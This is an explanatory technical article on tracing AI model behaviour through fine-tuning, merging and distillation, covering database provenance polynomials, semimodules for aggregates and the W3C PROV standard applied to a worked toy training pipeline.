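# Formal provenance records for AI models: tracing behaviour through fine-tuning, merging and distillation

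## How models are made from other models, and what a provenance record is

AI developers often build new models out of existing ones. They train an old model further, average several models into one, or train a new model on an older model's answers, and a single product may go through all three in turn. Provenance means where a thing came from and how it was made. A provenance record is a structured account of the inputs, steps and parties that produced it. Art historians and archaeologists rely on such accounts to judge whether an object is genuine, and database researchers have given them a mathematical form. AI developers need them when a finished model with several ancestors behaves oddly and someone has to find out where the behaviour came from.

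OpenAI went through such a search after its models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit grew in later versions. The first good clue was that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The company then took outputs from reinforcement learning, training that rewards some outputs and penalises others, and compared those containing the creature words with outputs for the same task that lacked them. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words.

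That accounted for goblins under the Nerdy setting, but they also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training, saw them rise by nearly the same proportion, and inferred that the style had spread from responses with the setting to responses without it. This could plausibly have happened because the company reuses its models' outputs as training text. A search of the data for one stage of GPT-5.5's training found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

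The data search is direct evidence of what the training set contained. The evidence for the spread from one condition to the other is weaker. It is inferred from two curves that rose together, and OpenAI described no training run that left out only the Nerdy reward.

### The operations

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first train a base model on a very large body of general data and then refine it in a stage called post-training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment. A long training run produces many checkpoints, so a statement that one model "came from" another is incomplete unless it specifies the checkpoint.

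Fine-tuning means training one existing model further on a chosen dataset to produce one new model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) expresses this as a function, θ′ = FT(θ, D, c). The new parameters θ′ depend on the starting parameters θ, the dataset D and the configuration c, which covers settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

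A merge is a new model computed directly from the weights of two or more models. It needs no further training data and can be as simple as a weighted average. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, notes that people sometimes merge models without a graphics processor, and puts merges at roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Because a merged model has two or more parents, it doesn't fit the family tree that fine-tuning alone produces, in which every model has one parent. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* leaves merges out for this reason.

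Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. It doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so the two models can differ in size and design. Preference tuning trains a model towards outputs preferred by people, a reward model (a model that scores outputs) or another model. Some methods use a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Others score rollouts, which are outputs that the model itself generates during training.

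Real pipelines apply several of these operations in sequence. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) documents one such pipeline. The team trained a one-billion-parameter base model for mathematics, then distilled into it 5.5 million solutions from VibeThinker-3B. At every position in a solution, the student had to match the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely next tokens (the word fragments that models read and produce), so the training signal contained more information than the visible text. The team averaged the last five checkpoints of that stage, then preference-tuned the average on pairs in which the chosen answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed. Next came a short fine-tuning stage, partly on solutions from two newer Qwen models and partly on solutions from the model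 in training, and the team averaged the result with the checkpoint from just before that stage. They then fine-tuned again, averaged again and finished with a third round of reinforcement learning. In total, at least five other models supplied text for this model's post-training.

Larger developers do much the same. NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with distillation from several specialised teachers. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the company InfiX AI fine-tuned a single base model into several variants, merged variants into a student, and then trained the student against more than ten teachers descended from the same base. If the student and a teacher share a behaviour, the student may have acquired it through distillation, or both may have inherited it from the base.

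A very large number of models might be related in these ways. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring kinship between models from their weights alone, reports that Hugging Face held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026.

### A small example

An invented example with one of each kind of step is easier to reason about than any of these. It starts with a base model B and a separate teacher model T, and ends with a model P2.

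| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | base model B, dataset D1 | F1 |
| Fine-tuning | base model B, dataset D2 | F2 |
| Merge | F1, F2 | M |
| Generating answers | teacher T, a set of prompts | dataset R |
| Distillation | M, dataset R | S |
| Preference tuning | S, reward model W | P1 |
| Preference tuning | P1, reward model W | P2 |

P2 has a verbal tic that its makers did not intend. The tic could have come from D1 or D2, from T's answers, or from W's scoring, or it could have been in B all along. It could also have been weak in S and grown stronger over the two rounds of preference tuning, as happened with the goblins.

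To make some of the steps computable by hand, suppose that B, F1 and F2 have only two parameters each: B = (1, 1), F1 = (3, 1) and F2 = (1, 5). Fine-tuning on D1 raised only the first parameter, by 2, and fine-tuning on D2 raised only the second, by 4. If the makers merge F1 and F2 by plain averaging, M = (2, 3). In a real model, the two fine-tuning runs would change many of the same parameters. But in a real model, as in this example, nobody can identify a single parameter as the tic.

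P2's lineage is the graph of models and datasets from which it derives. A model's parents are the models used directly in the step that makes it, and its ancestors are the models reached by following the links further back, including links that run through a dataset. M is a parent of S, and T is an ancestor of S because T generated R. W is a parent of P1 because it is an input to the step that made P1, but none of W's parameters end up in P1. A useful record therefore has to give each input's role as well as its name.

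Database researchers use "lineage" and "provenance" more loosely. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses "lineage" both for provenance in general and for one method, which lists the input rows that contributed to a result. For models, it helps to use "lineage" for the graph of ancestors and "provenance record" for the fuller account, which also includes settings, dates and responsible parties.

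### Three things one may want to know

When P2's makers ask where the tic came from, they may want to know what went into P2, what would be different if some part of that had been left out, or why P2 behaves as it does.

The common definitions of provenance best fit the historical question of what went into P2. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) uses "data provenance" to mean where a piece of data came from and how it got into the database. *PROV-DM*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance in terms of the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. The table above gives a first answer of this kind for P2.

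It is hard to decide how much a provenance record should include. *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) considers a policy of recording everything and asks whether that would mean every function call, every instruction, or even what the programmer had for breakfast. Records for models need more detail than one might expect. Prignano and colleagues trained three copies of one base model on the same mixture of data, varying only the learning-rate settings and the random seed used to shuffle the data. With one prompting method, the copies scored 67.4%, 66.2% and 64.0% on a mathematics benchmark. If the records left out the seed and the learning rate, they would be identical for all three models.

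An input can be part of a result's lineage even if the result would be the same without it. Cheney and colleagues give a simple example in which a query on a travel database asks for the agencies that offer boat tours. One agency, BayTours, appears in the answer, and the lineage of that answer contains three rows: the agency's own entry and its two boat tours. BayTours still appears if either tour is deleted, because the other tour is enough, but it disappears if the agency's entry is deleted.

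In *Model Lakes*, Pal, Bau and Miller (2025) apply this kind of question to models, asking which training items' absence would have changed a given decision most. In the toy example, part of the answer is arithmetic. Removing F1 from the average leaves F2 alone, so M becomes (1, 5). Replacing F1 with the untouched base model makes M (1, 3) instead. Both are fair readings of "without F1", so the question can't be answered until we specify what, if anything, replaces F1. Arithmetic can't show what S would have been, so to find out, the makers have to train S again from the altered M or find an approximation they trust.

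Cheney gave a formal account of how much a record must contain for someone to answer such questions. Suppose a program computes a function f, and each run leaves a record that someone can evaluate like a small program. The weakest requirement is that evaluating the record on the original inputs returns the original output. A record containing only the final answer, with no link to any input, meets this requirement. The strongest requirement is that the record returns the correct output for every possible input. An instruction to run f again meets that one, but may be just as unhelpful. Cheney proposed comparing records by the range of changed inputs for which they still give the correct output.

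On that scale, a complete training archive, with code, data, seeds and starting checkpoint, is close to the instruction to run f again. Its owner can test any deletion, but each test requires a new training run. The archive also has to record the software and hardware well enough for the run to be repeated, and Cheney doubted that anyone could fully record a program's environment. For a model that took months of computing to train, a method that predicts the effect of a deletion without retraining is far more useful than the archive alone.

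Explaining why P2 behaves as it does is harder still. Suppose the makers retrain without D1 and the tic disappears. They now know that D1 made a difference, but not what in D1 caused the tic, what change in the weights produced it, or which prompts would have triggered it. Cheney made the same point about ordinary software, where keeping the program and its inputs allows reruns and experiments but is "nearly useless as an explanation", especially for people who cannot debug the program. Pal and colleagues separate a model's history from its internal structure and its observable behaviour. Explaining the tic draws on all three, of which a provenance record covers the history.

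Prignano and colleagues also tested their three copies with a prompt that gets the model to reason before it answers. The copies scored 73.0%, 74.6% and 71.6%, and a model made by averaging their weights equally scored 80.2%. A complete record of that merging step fits on one line, a third of each copy, but nobody could have predicted the 80.2% from it.

Researchers developed formal provenance mainly for the first two kinds of question, and for computations whose steps have a known meaning. The standard example is a database query, because the query language defines what each operation does to each row. One can therefore attach a symbol to every input row and carry the symbols through the query. This produces an expression, called a provenance polynomial, that shows which combinations of rows yield the result. Scientific workflows, in which one program feeds another, have looser records such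 as PROV graphs. These link things, steps and responsible parties, but do not always define what happened inside a step.

Training falls between the two. Each update to the weights is ordinary arithmetic, defined as exactly as any operation in a query. But P2's makers care about how the weights determine what the model says, and no language reference defines that. Pal and colleagues add that every aspect of training can affect every decision a model makes. Under the database rule of including every input that contributed, a list of the inputs on which one sentence from P2 might depend could cover nearly all of the training data.

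## Database provenance: tracing results with algebra

A flat list of contributing inputs is too coarse even for a small database query. In the travel example from Cheney and colleagues, the list for the agency BayTours held three rows but did not show that either boat tour was enough to produce the result without the other. One finer record, the provenance polynomial, lets a reader calculate what the answer would have been without a given input.

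These are the rows that matter in the example. Each has a provenance token, a symbol that stands for the row wherever the query uses it.

| Token | Table | Row |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, 415-1200 |
| t2 | Agencies | HarborCruz, Santa Cruz, 831-3000 |
| t5 | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| t6 | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |
| t7 | Tours | HarborCruz, Monterey, boat, $200 |

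The query matches agencies to tours by name, keeps the boat tours, and returns each agency's name and phone number. The answer has two rows, one for BayTours and one for HarborCruz.

### Where, why and how

Where-provenance identifies the cells from which a query copied a value. The number 415-1200 comes from the phone cell of t1. The name "BayTours" occurs in both tables. It comes from t1 if the query takes names from the agency table, or from t5 and t6 if the query takes them from the tour table. Both versions of the query return the same rows on any database, so where-provenance depends on the query's wording as well as on the data.

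Buneman and colleagues, who introduced the distinction, defined why-provenance as the source data that had some influence on the existence of a row in the answer. In practice it is a collection of witnesses, which are sets of input rows that are each enough to produce the result. BayTours has two witnesses, {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}. Adding any irrelevant row to a witness gives another witness, so a complete collection could be enormous. The definition therefore keeps only the sets that the query itself puts together.

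How-provenance also shows how the query combined the rows. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) proposed writing it as a polynomial, in which multiplication means that rows were used together and addition means that they were used as alternatives. The polynomial is t1·t5 + t1·t6 for BayTours and t2·t7 for HarborCruz.

For BayTours the polynomial adds little to the two witnesses, but it adds more when a query uses the same row several times. Green and colleagues took a table of three rows, with tokens p, r and s, and a query that joins the table to itself in two ways. One row of the answer has the polynomial 2r² + rs. Two of its three derivations use r twice, and the third uses r and s together. Another row has the polynomial 2s² + rs. A flat list of contributing inputs would be {r, s} for both rows. Yet if r is wrong and someone deletes it, the first row disappears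 and the second survives, because two of its derivations use only s.

### The algebra behind the polynomials

Green and colleagues started from four existing kinds of annotated table, in which each row carried a truth condition, a number of copies, a probabilistic event or a set of contributing rows. The calculations on the annotations looked strikingly alike. They share a structure called a commutative semiring: a set with an addition, a multiplication and two special elements, 0 and 1, that obeys these laws for all a, b and c.

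- Addition: a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c, a + b = b + a, and a + 0 = a.
- Multiplication: a·(b·c) = (a·b)·c, a·b = b·a, and a·1 = a.
- The two together: a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c, and a·0 = 0.

The whole numbers from zero upwards form a commutative semiring. So do the values true and false, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. A semiring doesn't require subtraction or division.

Each operation in a positive query (one that never tests for the absence of a row) has a fixed effect on the annotations. A union adds the annotations of a row that occurs in both tables. A join multiplies the annotations of the rows it matches. A filter multiplies by 1 to keep a row and by 0 to discard it. If dropping columns leaves several rows identical, the database keeps one and adds up their annotations. For BayTours, the join produces t1·t5 and t1·t6, and dropping the tour columns combines them into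 t1·t5 + t1·t6.

If the starting annotations are tokens, the results are polynomials with whole-number coefficients. ℕ[X] is the set of all such polynomials over a set of tokens X. Anyone who has stored a polynomial can later replace its tokens with values from whichever semiring suits the purpose. The table below does this for t1·t5 + t1·t6. The prices are those of the tours, and the other values are invented.

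| Purpose | Values of t1, t5, t6 | Plus means | Times means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is BayTours in the answer? | true, false, true | or | and | true |
| How many copies of the row? | 1, 2, 3 | add | multiply | 5 |
| What is the lowest price? | 0, 250, 400 | take the smaller | add | 250 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | public, secret, confidential | take the lower | take the higher | confidential |

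Polynomials can serve all these purposes because they satisfy only the equations that the semiring laws imply. Any choice of values for the tokens therefore extends in exactly one way to a homomorphism, a mapping of whole polynomials that preserves plus, times, 0 and 1. Green and colleagues proved that running the query on tokens and then substituting values gives the same annotations as substituting first and then running the query. In their three-row table, giving p, r and s the counts 2, 5 and 1 turns 2r² + rs into 55, the same number of copies that a direct calculation gives.

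The laws come from the query language. A database may join two tables in either order, and joining a table to a union gives the same rows as joining it to each part and then taking the union. Green and colleagues proved that identities of this kind hold for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, matched eight of the identities one to one with the eight laws above. The identity about joins and unions, for example, corresponds to a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. ℕ[X] is the most general annotation for positive queries in the sense that any other scheme that respects the identities can be calculated from it.

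Discarding information from the polynomial gives simpler records, in an order that *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) sets out. Dropping the coefficients of 2r² + rs leaves r² + rs, which no longer records the number of derivations. Dropping the exponents too leaves r + rs, which corresponds to the witnesses {r} and {r, s}. If r alone is enough, the second witness is redundant, and removing it leaves just r. The flat list {r, s} can't be recovered from this last record, because s no longer appears in it. *PUG* (2018) describes a system for explaining why rows are present in or missing from an answer. The system includes simplified provenance graphs for users who only need to know which input rows an output depends on.

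Where-provenance lies outside this hierarchy. Cheney and colleagues proved this with a one-row table with the value 1 in both columns, A and B. A query that swaps the columns returns the same row with the same annotation, whatever the semiring, although each 1 now comes from the other cell. Semiring annotations belong to whole rows, so they don't record when a value moves from one column to another.

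### The deletion test

Setting an input's token to 0 gives the result as it would have been without that input. In t1·t5 + t1·t6, setting t5 to 0 leaves t1·t6, so BayTours stays in the answer, while setting t1 to 0 leaves 0, so BayTours is removed. In the three-row table, setting r to 0 turns 2r² + rs into 0 and 2s² + rs into 2s².

The test is exact because setting tokens to 0 is a homomorphism, so deleting rows after the query has the same effect as deleting them before it. Provenance polynomials also have no subtraction, so surviving terms can never cancel. Orchestra, a system for exchanging updates across a network of databases, used an extension of the semiring method to filter updates by trust and to update its databases incrementally.

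Cheney compares records by the changes they cover. A polynomial covers every combination of deletions without rerunning the query, but it does not cover the insertion of a new row because it has no token for that row. A similar record for P2 would let its makers test the effect of removing D1, T's answers, or both without retraining. But P2's weights are numbers, and tracking the size of a number is much harder than tracking whether a row is present.

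### Why sums need more

*Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) shows the difficulty with a table of salaries. Department d1 has three employees, who earn 20, 10 and 15, and their rows have the tokens p1, p2 and p3. The query that lists departments is positive, and its polynomial for d1 is p1 + p2 + p3. The department stays in the list as long as it has at least one employee.

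The department's total salary is 45. If the third employee's row is deleted, the total should become 30. An annotation on the row containing 45 can keep or remove that row, but it can't change the 45 to 30.

One solution is to store a row for every possible total: 45 with all three employees present, 30 without the third, 35 without the second, 25 without the first, and 20, 10 and 15 for each employee alone. Each row would need an annotation that is non-zero only when certain employees are present and the others are absent. Three employees require seven rows, and in the worst case the number of possible totals grows exponentially with the number of employees.

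Amsterdamer and colleagues proved that no choice of semiring annotations on rows can avoid the problem. Their proof uses the maximum of two numbers, 10 in a row with the token x and 20 in a row with the token y. If only x is present, the maximum is 10, so the answer must contain a row for 10 with some polynomial in x and y. That polynomial must be true when only x is present and false when both are, because the maximum is then 20. But a polynomial built from plus and times can never go from true to false when another input appears. The same result holds for minimums and sums.

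Their solution was to annotate the values as well as the rows. The total for d1 becomes

p1⊗20 + p2⊗10 + p3⊗15.

The symbol ⊗ attaches a token to a number. If the tokens stand for how many times each row occurs, p1⊗20 means p1 copies of 20. The total is 45 when all three tokens are 1, and 30 when p3 is changed to 0. Two copies of the first row, three of the second and one of the third give 85. The expression needs one term per employee, rather than a row for every subset of employees.

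### The laws for annotated values

Calculating with such expressions requires rules for combining annotations with values. An algebraic structure called a semimodule supplies these rules. It consists of a semiring K of annotations, a set W of values that one can add in any order, and an operation * that scales a value by an annotation. W has its own zero, written 0W to distinguish it from the semiring's 0. The following laws hold for all annotations k and j and all values v and w.

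| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| k*(v + w) = k*v + k*w | Scaling a total is the same as scaling its parts |
| k*0W = 0W | Scaling nothing gives nothing |
| (k + j)*w = k*w + j*w | Alternative uses of a value contribute separately |
| 0*w = 0W | A removed input contributes nothing |
| (k·j)*w = k*(j*w) | Scaling by a product is the same as scaling in two steps |
| 1*w = w | An input used once, without conditions, keeps its value |

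Vectors with ordinary numbers as scalars obey the same laws, but a semimodule needs neither subtraction nor division. Multiplying 20 by an unknown token doesn't give a number, so Amsterdamer and colleagues added formal expressions such as p1⊗20 to the set of values and required them to obey the laws. Once the tokens have values, the expression simplifies. With p1 = p2 = 1 and p3 = 0, the last term vanishes by the fourth law, and 1⊗20 + 1⊗10 combine into 1⊗30.

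"Addition" in W can be any operation for which order and grouping don't matter and which has a neutral element, 0W. For the lowest salary, addition means taking the smaller of two numbers, and 0W is infinity, because the smaller of a salary and infinity is always the salary. If a deleted employee counted as a salary of 0, every deletion would bring the minimum down to 0. Averages have no such neutral element, so Amsterdamer and colleagues derive them from a sum and a count. Removing the first employee leaves a sum of 25 and a count of 2, which gives an average of 12.5. In the toy merge, removing F1 from the average of F1 and F2 also changes both the sum and the divisor, which is how M became (1, 5).

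Some annotations are also too crude to keep different values distinct. If annotations record only presence, with "or" as addition, then true + true = true, and the laws make 4 equal to 2: 4 = 2 + 2 = true⊗2 + true⊗2 = (true or true)⊗2 = true⊗2 = 2. These annotations work for maximums and minimums, where repeating a value changes nothing, but not for sums. Amsterdamer and colleagues proved that polynomials in ℕ[X] avoid this problem for every operation the framework allows, because their tokens can always take whole-number values.

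### When a later step tests a total

Many queries then use a total in a condition, such as keeping only departments whose total salary is exactly 30. Until the tokens have values, d1's total is a formal expression, so it is impossible to tell whether it equals 30.

Amsterdamer and colleagues left the decision open by turning the comparison itself into a token:

[p1⊗20 + p2⊗10 + p3⊗15 = 1⊗30].

The query multiplies d1's annotation by this token. Once p1, p2 and p3 have values, the comparison token becomes 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it doesn't. With all three employees present, the equation fails because 45 does not equal 30, so d1 is left out. Setting p3 = 0 removes the third employee, so the equation holds and d1 appears. Removing an input has added a row to the answer, which cannot happen in a positive query.

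The annotation also needs a factor to reflect that a department appears once in the list of totals, however many people it employs. Amsterdamer and colleagues introduced an operator δ for this, which maps 0 to 0 and any positive count to 1. The full annotation for d1 is δ(p1 + p2 + p3) multiplied by the comparison token. Later steps can treat the comparison like any other token, and even sum over rows that contain it, and the expressions still grow only polynomially with database size. But they become hard to read, and each comparison stays undecided until someone assigns values to the tokens. A training pipeline that keeps whichever checkpoint scores higher on a benchmark contains this kind of comparison.

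### Which inputs could change the result

A condition can affect a result without contributing any data to it. *Provenance Traces* (Cheney, Acar and Ahmed, 2008) gives the example `if x = 5 then y + 42 else x`. When x and y are both 5, the program adds 42 to y and returns 47. No data from x goes into that sum, but if x were 6, the result would be 6.

Dependency provenance covers such cases by linking an output to every input whose change could change that output, whether the input supplied data or only affected how the computation ran. For the program above, it includes both x and y. Where-provenance would include neither, because 47 is calculated, not copied.

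A provenance trace is a more detailed record from which one can extract dependency provenance. It labels every part of the input, the output and the intermediate results, and lists the steps that connect them. For the one-line program, the trace contains the test on x, its result (true), and the addition that followed. One can follow the links back from an output to find the steps that led to it, or forward from an input to find everything it affected.

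Cheney, Acar and Ahmed proved that these traces have consistency, meaning that a trace matches what happened in the run, and fidelity, meaning that it can be used to predict correctly how the program would behave on a changed input. If y becomes 8, repeating the recorded addition gives 50. If x becomes 6, the recorded test comes out differently, so the recorded addition no longer applies and the other branch has to run.

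The query language Cheney, Acar and Ahmed used includes sums, negation and tests for emptiness, so their traces cover operations that ordinary provenance polynomials do not. Where-provenance, dependency provenance and semiring provenance can all be extracted from the traces. Because full traces are so big, they did not expect a large database system to store them. They offered them instead as the most detailed record anyone might imagine, to be used as a standard for measuring what a practical record leaves out.

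### Difference and other unsettled cases

The best-studied gap in the algebra is difference, the operation R − S that keeps the rows of R not found in S. Researchers have proposed at least three ways to annotate the result when each table contains several copies of the same row, and these differ even in how many copies the result contains.

| Treatment of R − S | R has 5 copies, S has 3 | R has 3 copies, S has 5 |
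|---|---|---|
| Subtract, but stop at zero (called monus) | 2 | 0 |
| Subtract and allow negative numbers | 2 | −2 |
| Keep R's copies only if S has none | 0 | 0 |

In *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, Amsterdamer and colleagues checked these treatments against five further identities that hold for ordinary tables, with or without duplicate rows. One is that R ∪ (S − R) equals S ∪ (R − S). If a row has 5 copies in R and 3 in S, monus gives 5 on both sides. The treatment with negative numbers gives 3 on the left and 5 on the right, and the all-or-nothing treatment gives 5 on the left and 3 on the right.

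Monus fails in a different way, by breaking a rule that holds for ordinary tables: joining T to R − S gives the same result as joining T to R and to S separately and then taking the difference. Suppose the annotations are clearance levels, and the same row is secret in R and top secret in both S and T. Under monus, the row in R − S stays secret, and joining it to T produces a top-secret row. If the joins come first, both intermediate rows are top secret, and subtracting one from the other leaves nothing. A reader with top-secret clearance therefore sees the row under one query but not the other, although the two should be equivalent.

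Redefining subtraction would not fix this, because the other four identities already force it to be monus for these annotations. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead changed the annotations, replacing each clearance level with an explicit list of the levels whose holders may see the row. Ordinary set difference then satisfies every identity, though the annotations are longer. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) instead gives each fact two tokens, one for when it is true and one for when it is false, so that a polynomial can track absent facts as well as present ones.

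Recursion causes a different problem, because a row may then have infinitely many derivations. Green and colleagues considered a query that finds all connections in a network by repeatedly joining shorter ones. If the network contains a link from d to itself, with token s, the connection from d to d has the annotation s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + ⋯. They extended the method to such infinite series, which requires semirings in which infinite sums are defined. In *Data Flow Control* (2026), Summers and Wu wrote that difference, recursion and calculations over sliding windows of rows still had no universally accepted formulation.

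Even for positive queries, the polynomial depends on how the query is written, because it records one particular way of computing the answer. Cheney and colleagues compare a query that returns a table unchanged with one that adds a redundant check that some row has the same first value. Both return the same set of rows, but a row with the token t has the annotation t under the first query and may have t² + t·t′ under the second, where t′ is another row's token. Summers and Wu warn against rules that depend on a polynomial's written form. The expression t1·s1 + t1·s2 contains four symbols, while the equal expression t1·(s1 + s2) contains three, and which one a database stores can depend on how it runs the query.

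Working systems exist despite these gaps. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an extension to the PostgreSQL database that supports semirings, monus and annotated sums. It stores expressions as a shared graph, so a part used in many results needs storing only once. Across their benchmarks, queries took about two to three times as long with tracking as without it. The slowdown varies between systems, and Summers and Wu cite figures from 20% to 10,000-fold. ProvSQL also accepts queries that calculate with earlier totals, but Sen and colleagues left these out of their formal account because they saw no clear meaning for them in arbitrary semirings.

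### What the method requires

Because query operations have a known meaning, rules for how joins and unions combine annotations can be defined once and applied to any query. If a record states only that a script turned one file into another, no rule exists for carrying annotations through that step. A plain merge of models easily meets the requirement that operations have a known meaning. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, meets it too, but it computes each update from the weights that earlier updates produced.

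Tracing results this way requires algebraic laws as well as known operations, because substituting values after the computation is safe only if it gives the same result as substituting them before. Outside databases, the two results can differ. In *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics*, Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza (2023) annotated the statements of an ontology, a formal description of concepts and the relations between them, and tracked which conclusions followed from which statements. They could guarantee correct substitution only for semirings in which a + a = a. That condition rules out ordinary counting, which the salary totals depend on.

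The deletion test also needs a zero that means "this input was absent". Zero has that meaning for a row in a table, and the semimodule supplies the right neutral value for a salary in a sum or a minimum. The choice is harder for a parent model. In the toy example, fine-tuning on D1 added (2, 0) to the base model B = (1, 1) to produce F1 = (3, 1). Setting B's contribution to zero leaves (2, 0), but training on D1 without B would not have produced that model.

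## Workflow provenance: recording a model's history as a graph

Researchers often need to trace a result through programs for which nobody has defined algebraic rules. A brain-imaging study, for example, may pass its scans through several programs, none of which works like a database join. Scientific workflow systems record each program's inputs and outputs, but not what happens inside it. Such a record supports fewer calculations than a provenance polynomial, but it can cover any kind of step, including a training run.

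A workflow engine is software that runs the whole sequence, calling each program in turn and passing the data along. In *The Rationale of PROV*, Moreau, Groth and colleagues (2015) give several reasons why these systems shaped provenance records so much. Scientists want to repeat their experiments, and the engine is a central place to record everything. Users also find the record easy to read because they built the workflow themselves. The record is usually a directed graph, with data and steps as nodes and inputs and outputs as edges.

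Workflow researchers distinguish prospective provenance, which describes the planned steps, from retrospective provenance, which describes what happened in a particular run. The plan for the merge in the running example might be "average the two best fine-tuned models". Only the retrospective record shows that these models were F1 and F2. If a training job crashes and an engineer restarts it from an older checkpoint, the plan won't show that either. Anyone tracing P2's verbal tic needs the retrospective record, but comparing it with the plan can show where something went wrong.

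### From the Open Provenance Model to PROV

Early workflow systems kept their records in different forms. In 2006 a group of researchers set a "Provenance Challenge" to compare them. Seventeen teams represented the same workflow, based on a brain-imaging experiment, and answered the same questions about its results. In a second challenge, 14 teams combined records from different systems as if each system had run part of one workflow. The community wrote up the emerging consensus as the Open Provenance Model. A third challenge, in 2009, showed that systems could export records in this form and import each other's.

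W3C then began work on a standard, and published PROV in April 2013. During that work, "artifact" became "entity", "process execution" became "activity" and "recipe" became "plan". The table gives the main terms as W3C defines them, with examples from the toy pipeline.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical, digital, conceptual or other thing with some fixed aspects | F1, or the dataset D1 |
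| Activity | Something that occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities | The training run that made F1 |
| Agent | Something that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity | The company that ran the training |
| used | An activity began to use an entity | The run used B |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity | The run produced F1 |
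| wasDerivedFrom | An entity results from transforming, updating or building on another | F1 came from B |
| Bundle | A named set of provenance statements, which is itself an entity | The publisher's own record of how it made B |

An entity in PROV has "fixed aspects", so a thing that changes may need to be recorded as several entities. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge can be two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge". A model in training changes with every update, so each checkpoint that a later step uses has to be its own entity. The same applies to each version of a commercial model that a company updates without changing its name. PROV's specializationOf relation can link each checkpoint to the product name the company offers it under.

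An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a training job may load a dataset and then filter out every example in it before producing a model. PROV requires a derivation to involve some influence but sets no test for it, so whoever writes the record has to decide whether there was any.

Bundles record who is responsible for a set of statements. P2's makers may know how they fine-tuned B but rely on its publisher's account of how B was made. They can put that account in a separate bundle attributed to the publisher. Under the rules in W3C's *prov constraints*, software checks each bundle independently. Two bundles can therefore both pass even if one contains the statement that model X derives from model Y and the other contains the statement that Y derives from X. If both statements are in the same bundle, the check fails, because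 a derived entity must come into existence strictly after its source.

### Why derivation is not transitive

P2 derives from P1, and P1 derives from S, but PROV does not let one conclude that P2 derives from S. W3C states that no inference makes wasDerivedFrom transitive.

An earlier draft had described derivation as transitive, and in January 2013 a user asked why this had disappeared. The working group replied, in W3C's *Re: prov-o rec confusion*, that its members had not reached consensus. Some kinds of derivation are transitive, but the group had also seen examples in which transitivity did not obviously hold. In the earlier Open Provenance Model, by contrast, edges stand for causal dependencies, and following chains of them gives a summary of those dependencies, according to Open Provenance's *OPM1 01Review Inferences*.

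The toy models show that a chain of derivations can link a model to a dataset that had no effect on it. Fine-tuning B on D1 to make F1 changed only the first of the two parameters. Suppose someone builds a new model, N, by copying F1's second parameter and training the first from scratch. N derives from F1, and F1 derives from D1. Yet N would be the same if D1 had never existed, because fine-tuning on D1 did not change the copied parameter. Real developers also reuse parts of models, for instance by keeping some layers and replacing others.

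One can still find all of a model's ancestors by following edges back as far as they go. This produces a list of models and datasets that might have contributed, but each one's contribution still has to be established. W3C invited users who need transitivity to define a narrower, transitive relation as a sub-property of wasDerivedFrom. For models this would be a mistake, because every pair linked by a sub-property also counts as linked by the broader relation, so N would be recorded as derived from D1. A separate "has ancestor" relation, which implies only that a path exists, avoids the problem.

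Paths through activities need even more care. Suppose a training job saves checkpoint P1, then reads a new dataset D3 and saves P2. If the record treats the job as one activity that used D3 and generated P1, a search along those two edges wrongly lists D3 among the inputs to P1. W3C gives a similar counterexample to explain why wasInformedBy, its relation between communicating activities, is not transitive either. Makers can prevent the error by recording a derivation edge for each checkpoint, or by splitting the job into two activities just after it saved P1.

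### The running example in PROV

To encode the toy pipeline, we use Q for the set of prompts its makers gave to T. The graph has 13 entities and seven activities.

| Activity | used | Generated | wasDerivedFrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| tune1 | B (starting weights), D1 (training data) | F1 | F1 → B, F1 → D1 |
| tune2 | B (starting weights), D2 (training data) | F2 | F2 → B, F2 → D2 |
| merge | F1 (merged weights), F2 (merged weights) | M | M → F1, M → F2 |
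| answer | T (teacher), Q (prompts) | R | R → T, R → Q |
| distil | M (starting weights), R (training data) | S | S → M, S → R |
| pref1 | S (starting weights), W (reward model) | P1 | P1 → S, P1 → W |
| pref2 | P1 (starting weights), W (reward model) | P2 | P2 → P1, P2 → W |
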